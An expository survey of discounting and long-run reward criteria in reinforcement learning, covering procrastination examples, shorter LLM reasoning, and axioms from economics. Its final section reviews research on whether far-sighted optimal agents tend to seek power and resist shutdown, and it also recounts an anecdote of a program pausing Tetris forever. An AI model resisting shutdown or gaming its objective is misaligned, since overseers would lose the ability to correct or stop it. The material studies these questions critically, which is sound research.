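Discounting encourages an agent to reach a reward sooner, but it also makes a cost count for less the longer the agent puts it off. Georgiev and colleagues give an example with a row of six positions, numbered 0 to 5. A robot starts at 0 and has to reach 5. Each step from position n costs n + 1, so going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also stay at 0 for a cost of 1 per step.

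Without discounting, staying forever has an infinite total cost, so the robot goes to the goal. With discounting, staying is optimal for every γ below about 0.916. At γ = 0.9, for example, staying forever costs 10 and going costs about 11.4. Georgiev and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the real costs without discounting and letting the robot stop at the goal, where it incurs no more costs.

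### Shorter reasoning in language models

A language model that solves math problems by writing out its reasoning faces something like the fixed button with a deadline. A verifier program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Each token, a word or part of a word, is a step that earns no reward by itself. Without discounting, the expected return equals the probability of a correct answer. A correct answer after 700 tokens is then worth as much as one after 200, provided the model finishes within the token limit.

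Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, break this tie with a discount. Let p be a policy's probability of success, L the average length of its successful runs, and H the token limit. The discounted return is

p − (1 − γ)p(L − 1) + remainder,

where the remainder is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)² in size. As γ approaches 1, any difference in p outweighs everything else. If two policies have the same p, the second term favors the shorter one. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers.

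This holds within any restricted class of policies, which matters because a neural network cannot represent every policy. If the class is finite, it contains a Blackwell-optimal policy. A language model samples its tokens during training, so its possible policies form an infinite class, but a deployed model that always picks the most probable token has only finitely many.

If γ is too low, the model gives up accuracy for speed. In an example from Ayoub and colleagues, one policy always succeeds in three or four steps, while another takes two steps but can fail. If the reliable policy takes four steps 10% of the time and the quick one succeeds 90% of the time, the quick one is better for every γ below about 0.908. With long answers, even γ = 0.999 can be too low, because at that discount 91% accuracy with 218 tokens is worth no more than 87% with 170.

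The general bounds on discount thresholds don't help in practice, because every possible token sequence is a separate state. Ayoub and colleagues instead look for the smallest γ at which training accuracy still matches that of undiscounted training.

In the experiments, they multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They did not discount the final answer or a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalized updates that moved the model far from a recent copy of itself, because a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Shorter answers provide less training data, so where this mattered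 they adjusted the number of answers per question to even out the totals.

| Model | Test | Accuracy (%), undiscounted → discounted | Mean tokens, undiscounted → discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 → 91.07 | 218 → 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 → 81.07 | 125 → 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 → 64.55 | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 → 24.75 | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00 → 61.00 | 1,134 → 716 |
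| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 → 19.33 | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46 → 29.85 | 554 → 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91 → 35.67 | 1,060 → 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00 → 59.50 | 737 → 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00 → 10.67 | 891 → 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.21 → 27.43 | 522 → 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13 → 34.76 | 798 → 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. The GSM8K and MATH figures average three training runs with ten evaluations each, and the others average five evaluations. The large gains in accuracy are less certain than the reductions in length. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there amounts to fewer than two problems.

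Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount factor that gave the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy. They do not report the chosen values, so the results don't show how close to 1 γ has to be. In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

On GSM8K, the undiscounted models averaged 218 and 125 tokens, well below their limit of 786. Without discounting, length within the limit does not affect the return, so the objective favors neither brief answers nor ones that use up the limit. Qwen3 1.7B did often reach its limit, and Ayoub and colleagues raised it to 1,536 tokens.

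### The argument against discounting in continuing tasks

A language model starts afresh with each question, but a continuing task, such as routing internet traffic or managing a warehouse, is a single run with no natural end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting often fails to define a best policy in such tasks when the learner uses function approximation, which means computing its choices with a formula of limited size instead of storing a separate entry for every state.

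An optimal policy must be at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. Suppose the learner's formula cannot distinguish states A and B, so the learner has to take the same action in both. If one action is better from A and the other is better from B, each available policy is worse than the other from one of the two states, so neither is optimal.

One remedy is to weight the states and maximize the weighted sum of their values. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by the share of time that a policy spends there in the long run. They reject weights based on where the agent starts, because in a continuing task it may never return there. If the agent's first state is drawn from the long-run distribution, its expected reward at every step is the policy's gain g. The weighted sum of discounted values is therefore g/(1 − γ), and maximizing it means maximizing the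 gain, whatever γ is.

Ordinary Q-learning does not maximize that sum, because it is designed to raise the value of each state separately. In an example from Naik and colleagues, the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 later. If each round takes five steps and the larger reward comes on the fifth, the gain is 0.2 for the smaller reward and 0.4 for the larger. A discounted learner still chooses the smaller reward for γ below about 0.84. Raising γ would fix this, but the required value is not known in advance, and most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

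The objection to discounting is much weaker when every run has a proper beginning. Ayoub and colleagues weight each question by how often it occurs, which gives every policy a single score even under discounting. Naik and colleagues conclude that some representable policy always maximizes average reward, but giving every policy a score doesn't guarantee that one is best. Every choice in the naming game has a score too, and there is no best choice. Many neural networks assign every action a positive probability. If the best policy never takes a certain action, such a network can get ever closer to that policy without reaching it.

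Average reward can also favor pressing promptly if each press resets the button. Pressing the fixed button every t steps averages 1/t, so the agent should press at once. The rising button averages 0.5, 0.375 and 0.29 for t = 1, 2 and 3, so pressing at once is also best there, even though each press gives a reward of only 1/2. The unbounded button gives a reward of t every t steps, so it averages 1 for every t.

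The repeated version of a task can therefore have a different optimal policy from the original. Georgiev and colleagues analyze this for robots that receive a bonus and return to the start each time they reach the goal. In the six-position example, staying at 0 gives a lower average cost unless the bonus is more than 10 per arrival. A very large bonus causes a different problem. If there were also a two-step shortcut with a total cost of 20, the robot would take it whenever the bonus exceeded about 23, because it would collect the bonus more often.

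### Reward centering

In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) aim for a high average reward but keep discounting, with γ as a setting of the algorithm. Their learner subtracts a running estimate of its average reward from every reward. This removes the constant g/(1 − γ) from every state's value, which doesn't change which action is better. Near γ = 1, this constant can be far larger than the differences the learner has to detect.

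In a cycle of three states, one transition gives a reward of 3 and the others give nothing. At γ = 0.99, the discounted values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Centering, which subtracts the average reward from each reward, changes them to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Lowering γ to 0.8 reduces the ordinary values to between 3.9 and 6.2, but the centered values hardly change. In a queueing task, Q-learning with centering performed no worse as γ approached 1.

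Results on larger tasks were less clear. Wan and colleagues found that centering helped five well-known algorithms on many robot and Atari tasks. Long-term performance still declined when γ was very close to 1, though less sharply than without centering. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* reports a similar decline on some tasks.

 

That 2025 paper uses the simplest kind of centering, a moving average of the rewards received, so in practice someone still has to tune γ.

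Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the process never ends. Suppose pressing the fixed button ends the run, and the programmer adds 0.2 to every reward. At γ = 0.9, pressing at once is worth 1.2 and waiting forever is worth 2, so the agent never presses.

Theorists also study learners that maximize average reward directly. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (2026) concerns learning from one unbroken run and cites several results from 2025 and 2026 on how much data such learners need.

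### Play today, work tomorrow

An agent with several goals may discount them at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day, the agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 discounted at γ = 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 discounted at γ = 0.9. It values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

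| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Policy iteration can make the same mistake. If the current policy is to work every day, playing once is worth 3.2 and working is worth 3.0, so the algorithm switches to playing. Once the policy is to play every day, working once is worth 0.8 and playing is worth 1.0, so it never switches back. The algorithm therefore ends up with the worse of the two stationary policies. These results come from calculations rather than observations of a trained agent.

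Pitis proves that no method of combining the goals can meet a few plausible conditions and also avoid this problem in general. The combined preferences must obey the standard axioms of expected utility and must not change merely because time passes. Two options that are equally good for every goal must be equally good overall. The method must also give every goal some influence and work for any discount factors. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a sum of the separate values with fixed weights. When two policies are equally good for one goal, the comparison depends only on the other goal's discount factor, so the combination has to use that factor. The same argument applies with the goals reversed, so the method works only if the two factors are equal.

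Letting the rewards depend on the past solves this problem. If the agent remembers that a day has gone by, it can multiply the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. On the second day, play counts for 0.25 and work for 0.27, so the agent works as planned. Pitis's general method needs only one additional parameter per goal.

### Observed delays

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes simulations in which hyperbolic discounting made an agent procrastinate. Hyperbolic discounting reduces a reward's weight quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. It is time-inconsistent, like the discounting of Lattimore and Hutter's agent.

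In a popular anecdote, a program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. The story is weak evidence about how often trained agents delay, but the incentive is easy to reconstruct. Suppose losing gives −1, a paused game gives 0, and the player is about to lose. Pausing forever is then the best policy, with or without discounting. The agent avoids a penalty, whereas an agent that never presses the fixed button misses a reward it could have collected. A penalty for each paused step would make pausing forever worse than losing, but under discounting that penalty must exceed 1 − γ.

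An agent can also appear to procrastinate because it has learned badly. Wan and colleagues used a task in which a simulated humanoid had to stand up from the floor. In a typical run without restarts, the agent stayed in a small range of low positions for a long time, which they attribute to too little exploration. Random restarts, with a probability of 0.001 per step in the run they illustrate, made escape easier. In a maze test by Georgiev and colleagues, a purely greedy learner's paths to the goal ranged from 64 to 27,731 steps, while learners that explored at least a quarter of the time never needed more than 67. Every step carried a penalty, so indifference to delay cannot explain the longest path.

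### Universal agents with unlimited horizons

A perfect planner with an unlimited horizon can end up waiting forever. Hutter gives an example much like the rising button, with a one-time reward of (k − 1)/k for acting at step k. He says indifference between early and late rewards may be acceptable over a finite lifetime but can be catastrophic over an infinite one.

Learning does not stop an agent from putting things off. In the example where s days of work earn s² days of holiday, the book chapter *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* predicts that AIXI, the theoretical universal agent, would try both work and rest for a while, discover the rule, and then probably work forever, like an agent that knew the rule from the start. The chapter also conjectures that an unlimited horizon still leads to correct behavior in a broad class of better-behaved environments. This example may fall outside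 that class because its rewards can depend on events in the distant past.

To avoid an arbitrary time scale, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* favors a discount that gives step k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints k.

These weights have a finite sum, but the agent's effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. A step with a short description, such as step 2^1000, can outweigh much earlier steps without one, so the weights do not fall steadily. No program can compute K exactly, so the proposal remains theoretical.

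*Universal Intelligence* (2007) considers dropping the discount and allowing only environments with bounded total reward. All values are then finite, but there may still be no optimal policy, as in the rising button example. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) instead assumes either a discounted infinite horizon or a finite lifetime, and in both cases AIXI has at least one optimal policy.

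## What does each criterion assume about the far future?

Suppose an agent can give up 1,000,000 now in return for 0.001 more at every later step. It needs a billion steps to recover the loss, which is about 32 years if a step is a second and a billion years if a step is a year.

Under the catching-up criterion, the agent accepts the trade, because after a billion steps the later rewards outweigh the initial loss and its lead grows without limit. Under the long-run average, the agent accepts because its average reward rises by 0.001 and the initial loss has no effect on that average. A Blackwell-optimal agent also accepts, since the trade is worthwhile at every discount factor γ close enough to 1. All three agents would also give up a trillion for a millionth per step. With a fixed γ, the later rewards are worth 0.001γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1,000,000 only if 1 − γ is below about one billionth.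 At γ = 0.999999 they are worth about 1,000, a thousandth of the initial loss.

Choosing a criterion means making a value judgment about how much distant steps should count, and mathematics alone can't determine which judgment is right. The choice matters more when the steps are generations and the rewards are their levels of well-being, as in much of the economic literature.

### Five axioms for endless streams

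Breaking the criteria down into axioms can expose these judgments. Jonsson lists five that a ranking of bounded reward streams might satisfy. In the table, u ≿ v means that u is at least as good as v, u ≻ v means that u is strictly better, and u ~ v means that the two are equally good. The stream u[n] is u with every reward after step n replaced by 0.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
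| Sensitivity | Raising the reward at any step, without lowering another, is an improvement | If uₜ ≥ vₜ for all t and uₜ > vₜ for some t, then u ≻ v |
| Equal treatment | Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference | If u is v with two entries swapped, then u ~ v |
| Consistency | A stream that is strictly better at every late cutoff is at least as good overall | If u[n] ≻ v[n] for all n ≥ N, then u ≿ v |
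| Stationarity | Putting the same reward in front of both streams does not change their ranking | (c, u) ≿ (c, v) exactly when u ≿ v |
| Shift invariance | Adding the same stream to both does not change their ranking | If u ≿ v, then u + α ≿ v + α |

Shift invariance means that one more unit of reward counts the same for a rich generation as for a poor one, so the modeler has to account for any concern for the poor when converting income into reward.

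Discounting violates only equal treatment, and the long-run average violates only sensitivity. Catching-up, average overtaking and 0-discount optimality satisfy all five axioms. Blackwell optimality violates equal treatment because it favors the earlier of two equal rewards. It can also violate consistency, as in the choice between the streams 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 5/4, −1/8, −1/16, …. From step 2 on, the second stream always has the larger running total, by an amount that shrinks to zero. But its discounted value is 0.995 at γ = 0.99 and stays below 1, the value of the first stream, for every γ between 0.99 and 1, so a Blackwell-optimal agent takes the first.

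Jonsson proved that in a finite process, under any ranking that satisfies the five axioms, a policy that is optimal among stationary policies is also average-overtaking optimal among them. Suppose u and v come from stationary policies with the same gain, and let L = (L₁, L₂, …), where Lₙ is u's lead over v in total reward after n steps. The rewards at step n differ by Lₙ − Lₙ₋₁, so u − v = L − (0, L). By shift invariance, u ≿ v exactly when L ≿ (0, L), meaning that receiving L as a reward stream now is at least as good as receiving it one step later.

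Suppose that u ≿ v but the leads average −a, where a > 0. Repeated use of stationarity implies that L is at least as good as L postponed by k steps, for every k. But if k is large, the postponement raises the running total by about ka at every late date. Equal treatment and shift invariance together allow rewards to move between steps, so streams that end in zeros must rank by their totals. The postponed stream is therefore better by a definite margin at every late cutoff. Consistency and sensitivity then make it strictly better overall, which is a contradiction. So the average lead must be at least zero, which is what average overtaking requires.

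This theorem shows that, for anyone who accepts the axioms, a best stationary policy must be average-overtaking optimal. It does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. The catching-up criterion satisfies all five axioms, yet Denardo and Miller's three-state example can lack an optimal policy under it. Jonsson leaves open whether the theorem extends to policies that change over time.

### The limits of impartial rankings

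Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some rankings with equal treatment of generations and sensitivity can compare every pair of streams, not only those that stationary policies generate. But these complete rankings have serious defects. Peter Diamond had shown in 1965 that none of them is continuous, so arbitrarily small changes in the rewards can overturn a strict preference. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that none can be represented by giving better streams higher numbers.

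The second result follows from a short argument. Let q₁, q₂, … be a list of all the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For each real number x between 0 and 1, let u(x) be the stream that has 1 at step n if qₙ < x and 0 otherwise. Let v(x) be the same stream with one 0 raised to 1, so v(x) is better than u(x). For any larger number y, u(y) has 1 at infinitely many steps where u(x) has 0. If the extra 1 in v(x) is at a step where u(y) has 0, swapping two entries of v(x) moves it to a step where u(y) has 1. After the swap, v(x) is never above u(y) and is sometimes below it, so u(y) is better than v(x).

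If every stream had a number, each x would have an interval running from the number of u(x) to the number of v(x), and no two of these intervals would overlap. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than rational ones.

Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, extended the result to the overtaking criterion.

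Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking either. Suppose that each reward is drawn independently at random from 0 to 1, and that the ranking is regular enough for the event "stream x beats stream y" to have a probability. Reordering finitely many rewards doesn't affect this event, so its probability must be 0 or 1 by the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law. By symmetry, "y beats x" has the same probability, which must be 0 because the two streams can't beat each other. So almost all pairs are tied, and almost all streams are tied with some fixed stream x*.

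Raising every reward slightly makes a stream strictly better. Zame constructs a set of streams, with probability above one half, in which every reward can rise slightly without exceeding 1. Raising the rewards this way does not change the set's probability. Almost all the original streams tie with x*, and their raised versions beat it, so the two groups cannot overlap and their combined probability would exceed 1, which is impossible.

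The ranking therefore cannot be regular in this sense. Proving that irregular sets exist from the standard axioms of set theory requires the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. The weaker form of the axiom that most of economics relies on is not enough. Luc Lauwers independently reached a similar conclusion using a different branch of mathematics.

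Zame also claimed that under any ranking with equal treatment, almost all pairs of streams lack a strict winner. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* refuted this with a ranking that strictly compares almost all pairs. Zame had wrongly assumed that if neither of two sets contains a measurable part of positive probability, their union doesn't either. The proof outlined above assumes measurability, so this error does not affect it.

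These results matter less for finite processes than one might expect, because average overtaking has an explicit formula, treats all steps equally, and ranks every pair of streams that stationary policies generate. It leaves pairs unranked only among more irregular streams.

### Dictatorship of the present and of the future

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky instead gave up strict equality between generations to keep a complete ranking. In *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997), she calls a criterion a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is a date after which no change to either stream can reverse the ranking. It is a dictatorship of the future if no change to any finite number of early steps can reverse a ranking.

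By these definitions, discounting is a dictatorship of the present. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and one stream is ahead of another by 1 in discounted reward after 459 steps. The discounted rewards from all later steps add up to less than 1, so the first stream stays ahead even if it gets 0 at every later step and the other gets 1. The long-run average is a dictatorship of the future, since it ignores any finite number of steps.

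"Dictatorship" is a strong word for what discounting does. The cutoff date depends on which two streams the agent compares, so every generation's welfare counts for something. If two streams differ only at step 10,000, a discounting agent still prefers the one with the higher reward there.

Chichilnisky rejects the overtaking criterion for another reason, that it leaves many pairs of streams unranked. The criterion also comes close to a dictatorship of the future. If two streams have different long-run averages, it prefers the one with the higher average, however large the early losses, as in the million-for-0.001 trade. Early rewards can determine the ranking only when the averages are equal.

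Her alternative, first set out in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), adds a term for the present to a term for the future:

W(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + … + φ(u).

The weights wₜ are positive and have a finite sum, as in discounting. The term φ(u) depends only on the long run. It equals the limit of the rewards if they have one, and a long-run average can also serve as φ(u). Chichilnisky proved that every complete, continuous and sensitive ranking that avoids both dictatorships has this general form, if the rate at which one generation's utility trades off against another's does not depend on their utility levels.

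### A project that is always better started later

An agent that cares about both the present and the far future can have no optimal policy, even in a process with two states. Suppose an agent tries to maximize its discounted reward, with γ = 0.4, plus its long-run average reward. At each step until it builds, it can either "play" for a reward of 1 or "build", which gives 0 once and then 2 at every step forever.

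Building at step T gives a discounted sum of 1.667 − 0.333 × 0.4^(T−1) and an average of 2, so the total is

3.667 − 0.333 × 0.4^(T−1).

| Policy | Discounted sum | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at step 1 | 1.333 | 2 | 3.333 |
| Build at step 2 | 1.533 | 2 | 3.533 |
| Build at step 3 | 1.613 | 2 | 3.613 |
| Never build | 1.667 | 1 | 2.667 |

Building later is always better, but never building is worst. Building lowers the discounted part at every date, because it costs 1 immediately and the later gains are worth only 0.667. It raises the average by the same amount whatever the date. The agent can get close to the best value of both by building very late, but an agent that reconsiders at every step keeps postponing and ends up with the worst result.

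Either criterion alone has an optimal policy in this example. Discounting says never build, and the average says build at any time.

Raising γ to 0.5 or above removes the conflict for this project, because the discounted part no longer counts against building. But for any γ below 1, some other project creates the same conflict. At γ = 0.99, an agent with the same mixed criterion would rather never make the million-for-0.001 trade than make it before step 2,063. From then on, making the trade is better than never making it, but waiting one more step is always better still.

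Putting the same reward in front of two streams delays both by one step, which multiplies the difference between their discounted values by γ but leaves the difference between their averages unchanged. A criterion that adds the discounted value and the average can therefore rank the streams differently after the delay, which violates stationarity. MDP researchers have studied such combinations for decades, and the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), edited by Feinberg and Shwartz, has a chapter on "mixed criteria".

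*A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) similarly finds that Chichilnisky's criterion very often cannot be maximized in problems of economic growth. In its example, an economy consumes little until it has enough capital to sustain some very high level of utility forever. Since the economy can aim for any level, the long-run term has no upper bound. This argument needs unlimited utility, which Chichilnisky rules out, but the building example has no optimum even though its rewards never exceed 2. The 2015 paper also notes that successive decision-makers would disagree about the best plan even where one exists. It therefore treats them as players in a game and finds many equilibria that lead to different long-run levels of capital.

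Chichilnisky gives a condition that removes the conflict in one model, where a society consumes a renewable resource such as a forest and also benefits from the forest's size. An optimal path exists exactly when the discount rate falls to zero over time. If the rate is constant, the discounted part favors a smaller forest than the long-run term does, so society does better by putting off restoring the forest. The discounted part eventually favors the same size as the long-run term if the rate falls to zero, and that size gives the highest utility that society can sustain forever.

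A falling discount rate also gives the building example an optimal policy. Suppose step t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)), as Hutter proposes. Building at step T loses 1/(T(T + 1)) at that step and gains 1/(T + 1) over later steps. The net benefit is 0 at step 1, 1/6 at steps 2 and 3, and less after that, so steps 2 and 3 are both optimal. Because the weights are tied to fixed dates, an agent that reconsiders doesn't change its mind.

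There is some evidence that people discount at lower annual rates over longer periods. Chichilnisky cites experiments in which people used annual rates of about 15% for periods of up to five years, 10% for ten years, 5% for thirty to fifty years and 2% for a century, though she calls the evidence tentative.

In later work, Chichilnisky gave an existence theorem for her criterion. *Avoiding extinction* (Chichilnisky, 2009) also argues that maximizing the criterion is equivalent to maximizing discounted utility under the constraint that society survives in the long run. Such a constraint doesn't remove the difficulty by itself. If the agent in the building example maximizes only its discounted reward but must achieve a long-run average of 2, it has to build eventually but still does better by building later.

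### The case against discounting

The classic objection comes from utilitarian philosophy, and Zame quotes two of its best-known statements. Henry Sidgwick wrote that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". Ramsey held that a preference for earlier generations arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination".

Even low discount rates have large effects over long periods. At 2% a year, one death today counts as much as about 20,000 deaths in 500 years. Chichilnisky's examples are nuclear waste and climate change, where the costs come now and many of the benefits come fifty to a hundred years later. At 5% a year, a cost today is justified only if the benefit in a century is at least about 130 times as large.

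This objection is strongest when the steps represent different people's lives. Discounting doesn't neglect anyone when a company prefers earlier profits or an engineer gives less weight to a warehouse robot's later errors.

### The case for discounting

Without discounting, a criterion can require extreme sacrifices. In the opening trade, a generation must accept a finite loss of any size if each later generation gains a little, and its successors may have to do the same. With the rising annuity, an agent that always makes such a sacrifice never receives anything, so treating generations equally leaves all of them with nothing.

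Tjalling Koopmans derived impatience from other axioms in papers published in 1960 and 1972. Suppose a ranking assigns every bounded stream a finite number by adding up a separate contribution from each step. Stationarity requires each step's weight to be the same multiple, γ, of the weight before it. A stream with a reward of 1 at every step must have a finite value, so the weights must have a finite sum. This means γ must be below 1, so later rewards count for less. Someone who thinks treating all steps equally matters more can reply that the argument shows why we shouldn't require a number for every stream.

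A more recent set of axioms gives discounting less support. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask when a goal can be expressed as maximizing a sum of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had conjectured that all goals can be. They start from preferences over finite histories and lotteries between them, and add a fifth axiom, "temporal γ-indifference", to the four standard axioms of expected utility. Under this axiom, putting the same event t before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

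The preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are rewards r such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where u(h) is the utility of the history h. The factor can differ from event to event, and it can equal 1. If it is always 1, the fifth axiom says that an agent facing two equally likely histories, one of which must be delayed by the event t, does not care which. The axioms therefore determine how discounting has to work but do not require any.

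The axioms compare only finite histories, so they don't rank infinite streams. Bowling and colleagues add a separate rule for this: one policy is at least as good as another if its expected total is at least as high from some date onward. They describe the rule as one simple option among several. When γ is always 1, it is the strict overtaking comparison, so a goal can satisfy all the axioms and still leave an agent without an optimal policy.

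The risk of extinction can justify discounting without assuming impatience. If γ is humanity's chance of surviving each year, the discounted sum is expected welfare, which Sidgwick could accept. But this argument justifies only a discount rate equal to the actual risk. A rate of 2% would imply that humanity can expect to last about 50 years.

The risk of extinction is also uncertain, which can bring back the conclusion that discounting was meant to avoid. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk is 1% per step, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is one in a trillion per step. In the second case, the expected number of repayments of 0.001 is about a trillion, worth a billion in total. Multiplied by the 1% chance, that is about 10 million, so this person should give up the 1,000,000.

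## Does a longer horizon change how an agent treats power and shutdown?

The more weight an agent gives to distant rewards, the more its future options matter. Shutdown removes nearly all of them, so AI safety researchers have asked whether far-sighted agents tend to resist it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about how often an optimal agent would resist shutdown.

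### Shuffling the rewards

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in the state "off" forever, or enter a hall, from which it must go on to room A, B or C and stay there. Each state gives a fixed reward per step.

Under the long-run average, only the final state counts. If the four possible final states have different rewards, the agent shuts down only if "off" has the highest. "Off" gets the highest reward in a quarter of all the possible ways to assign the same rewards to the states, so the agent chooses the hall in the other three quarters. With 99 rooms, it would shut down in only 1% of them.

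Turner and colleagues say that a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards one starts with, it is true for at least as many shuffled versions as its opposite is. They prove that average-optimal policies tend in this sense to end up in the larger of two sets of final states, if the larger set contains a relabeled copy of the smaller and neither overlaps with the agent's other options. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others reachable. Avoiding the ghost is therefore average-optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

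Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the best discounted value from s, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and E averages over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1, "off" has a power of 1/2. The hall has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the largest of three draws. Power here means being well placed to pursue many different goals, which need not involve control over people.

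### How the result depends on γ

The hall has more power than "off" at every γ, but an impatient agent may still have reason to shut down, because it gives the hall's own reward more weight than a patient agent does. If the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are assigned at random to "off", the hall and the three rooms, shutting down is best in 50% of assignments at γ = 0.2, 40% at γ = 0.4 and 25% at γ = 0.9.

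Some of the theorems cover every γ, but only when one option's possible futures include a copy of the other's, with the same timing. The hall doesn't meet this condition because the agent can stay in "off" from the first step but can't stay in the hall.

The timing can matter even as γ approaches 1. Suppose rooms B and C are removed, and three of the four remaining states give 1 per step while the fourth gives 0. The table shows the best move for each arrangement under the long-run average and under Blackwell optimality, which requires a policy to be optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

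| State that gives 0 | Long-run average | Blackwell optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Tie | Tie |
| Off | Enter the hall | Enter the hall |
| Hall | Tie | Shut down |
| Room A | Shut down | Shut down |

Under the long-run average, one arrangement favors shutting down and one favors the hall. Under Blackwell optimality, two favor shutting down and one favors the hall, because a single step without reward breaks a tie. So the theorem about average-optimal policies does not hold for Blackwell-optimal ones in general. The two criteria agree when no final states tie, as in the example with three rooms. Turner and colleagues leave the general link between average-optimal behavior and behavior at γ close to 1 to future work.

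*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theory to many kinds of agents that do not choose optimally. It also shows that as the power at stake increases, a larger share of such an agent's possible settings leads it to seek power.

### What a count of reward functions leaves out

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what follows if an agent's desires are drawn at random. In a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. This matches the very impatient agent above, for which shutting down was best in half of the deals. When the agent will face further choices, Gallow finds biases towards acts that leave it more choices, leave less to chance, and preserve its current desires. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources, and concludes that these results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

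In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that a tendency to keep options open is very different from a tendency to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to save whales also benefits from more options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeler describes shutdown. Suppose we replace "off" with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. With 12 such states and three rooms, the best final state lies in Dreamland in 80% of arrangements, so by the same reasoning most agents will go there and stay. If that is right, adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. But if a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states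 about equally, then shuffling their rewards independently was the wrong way to predict its behavior, and the original count has the same weakness.

His last objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, and most ways of reassigning the values among these outcomes would favor a crime, but that doesn't mean the helper is honest by luck. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but warn that ones without bad incentives may be hard to find.

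Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behavior in the states it visited during training. If such a function favors shutdown in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting makes shutdown suboptimal when γ is high enough. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that trained systems do generalize, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

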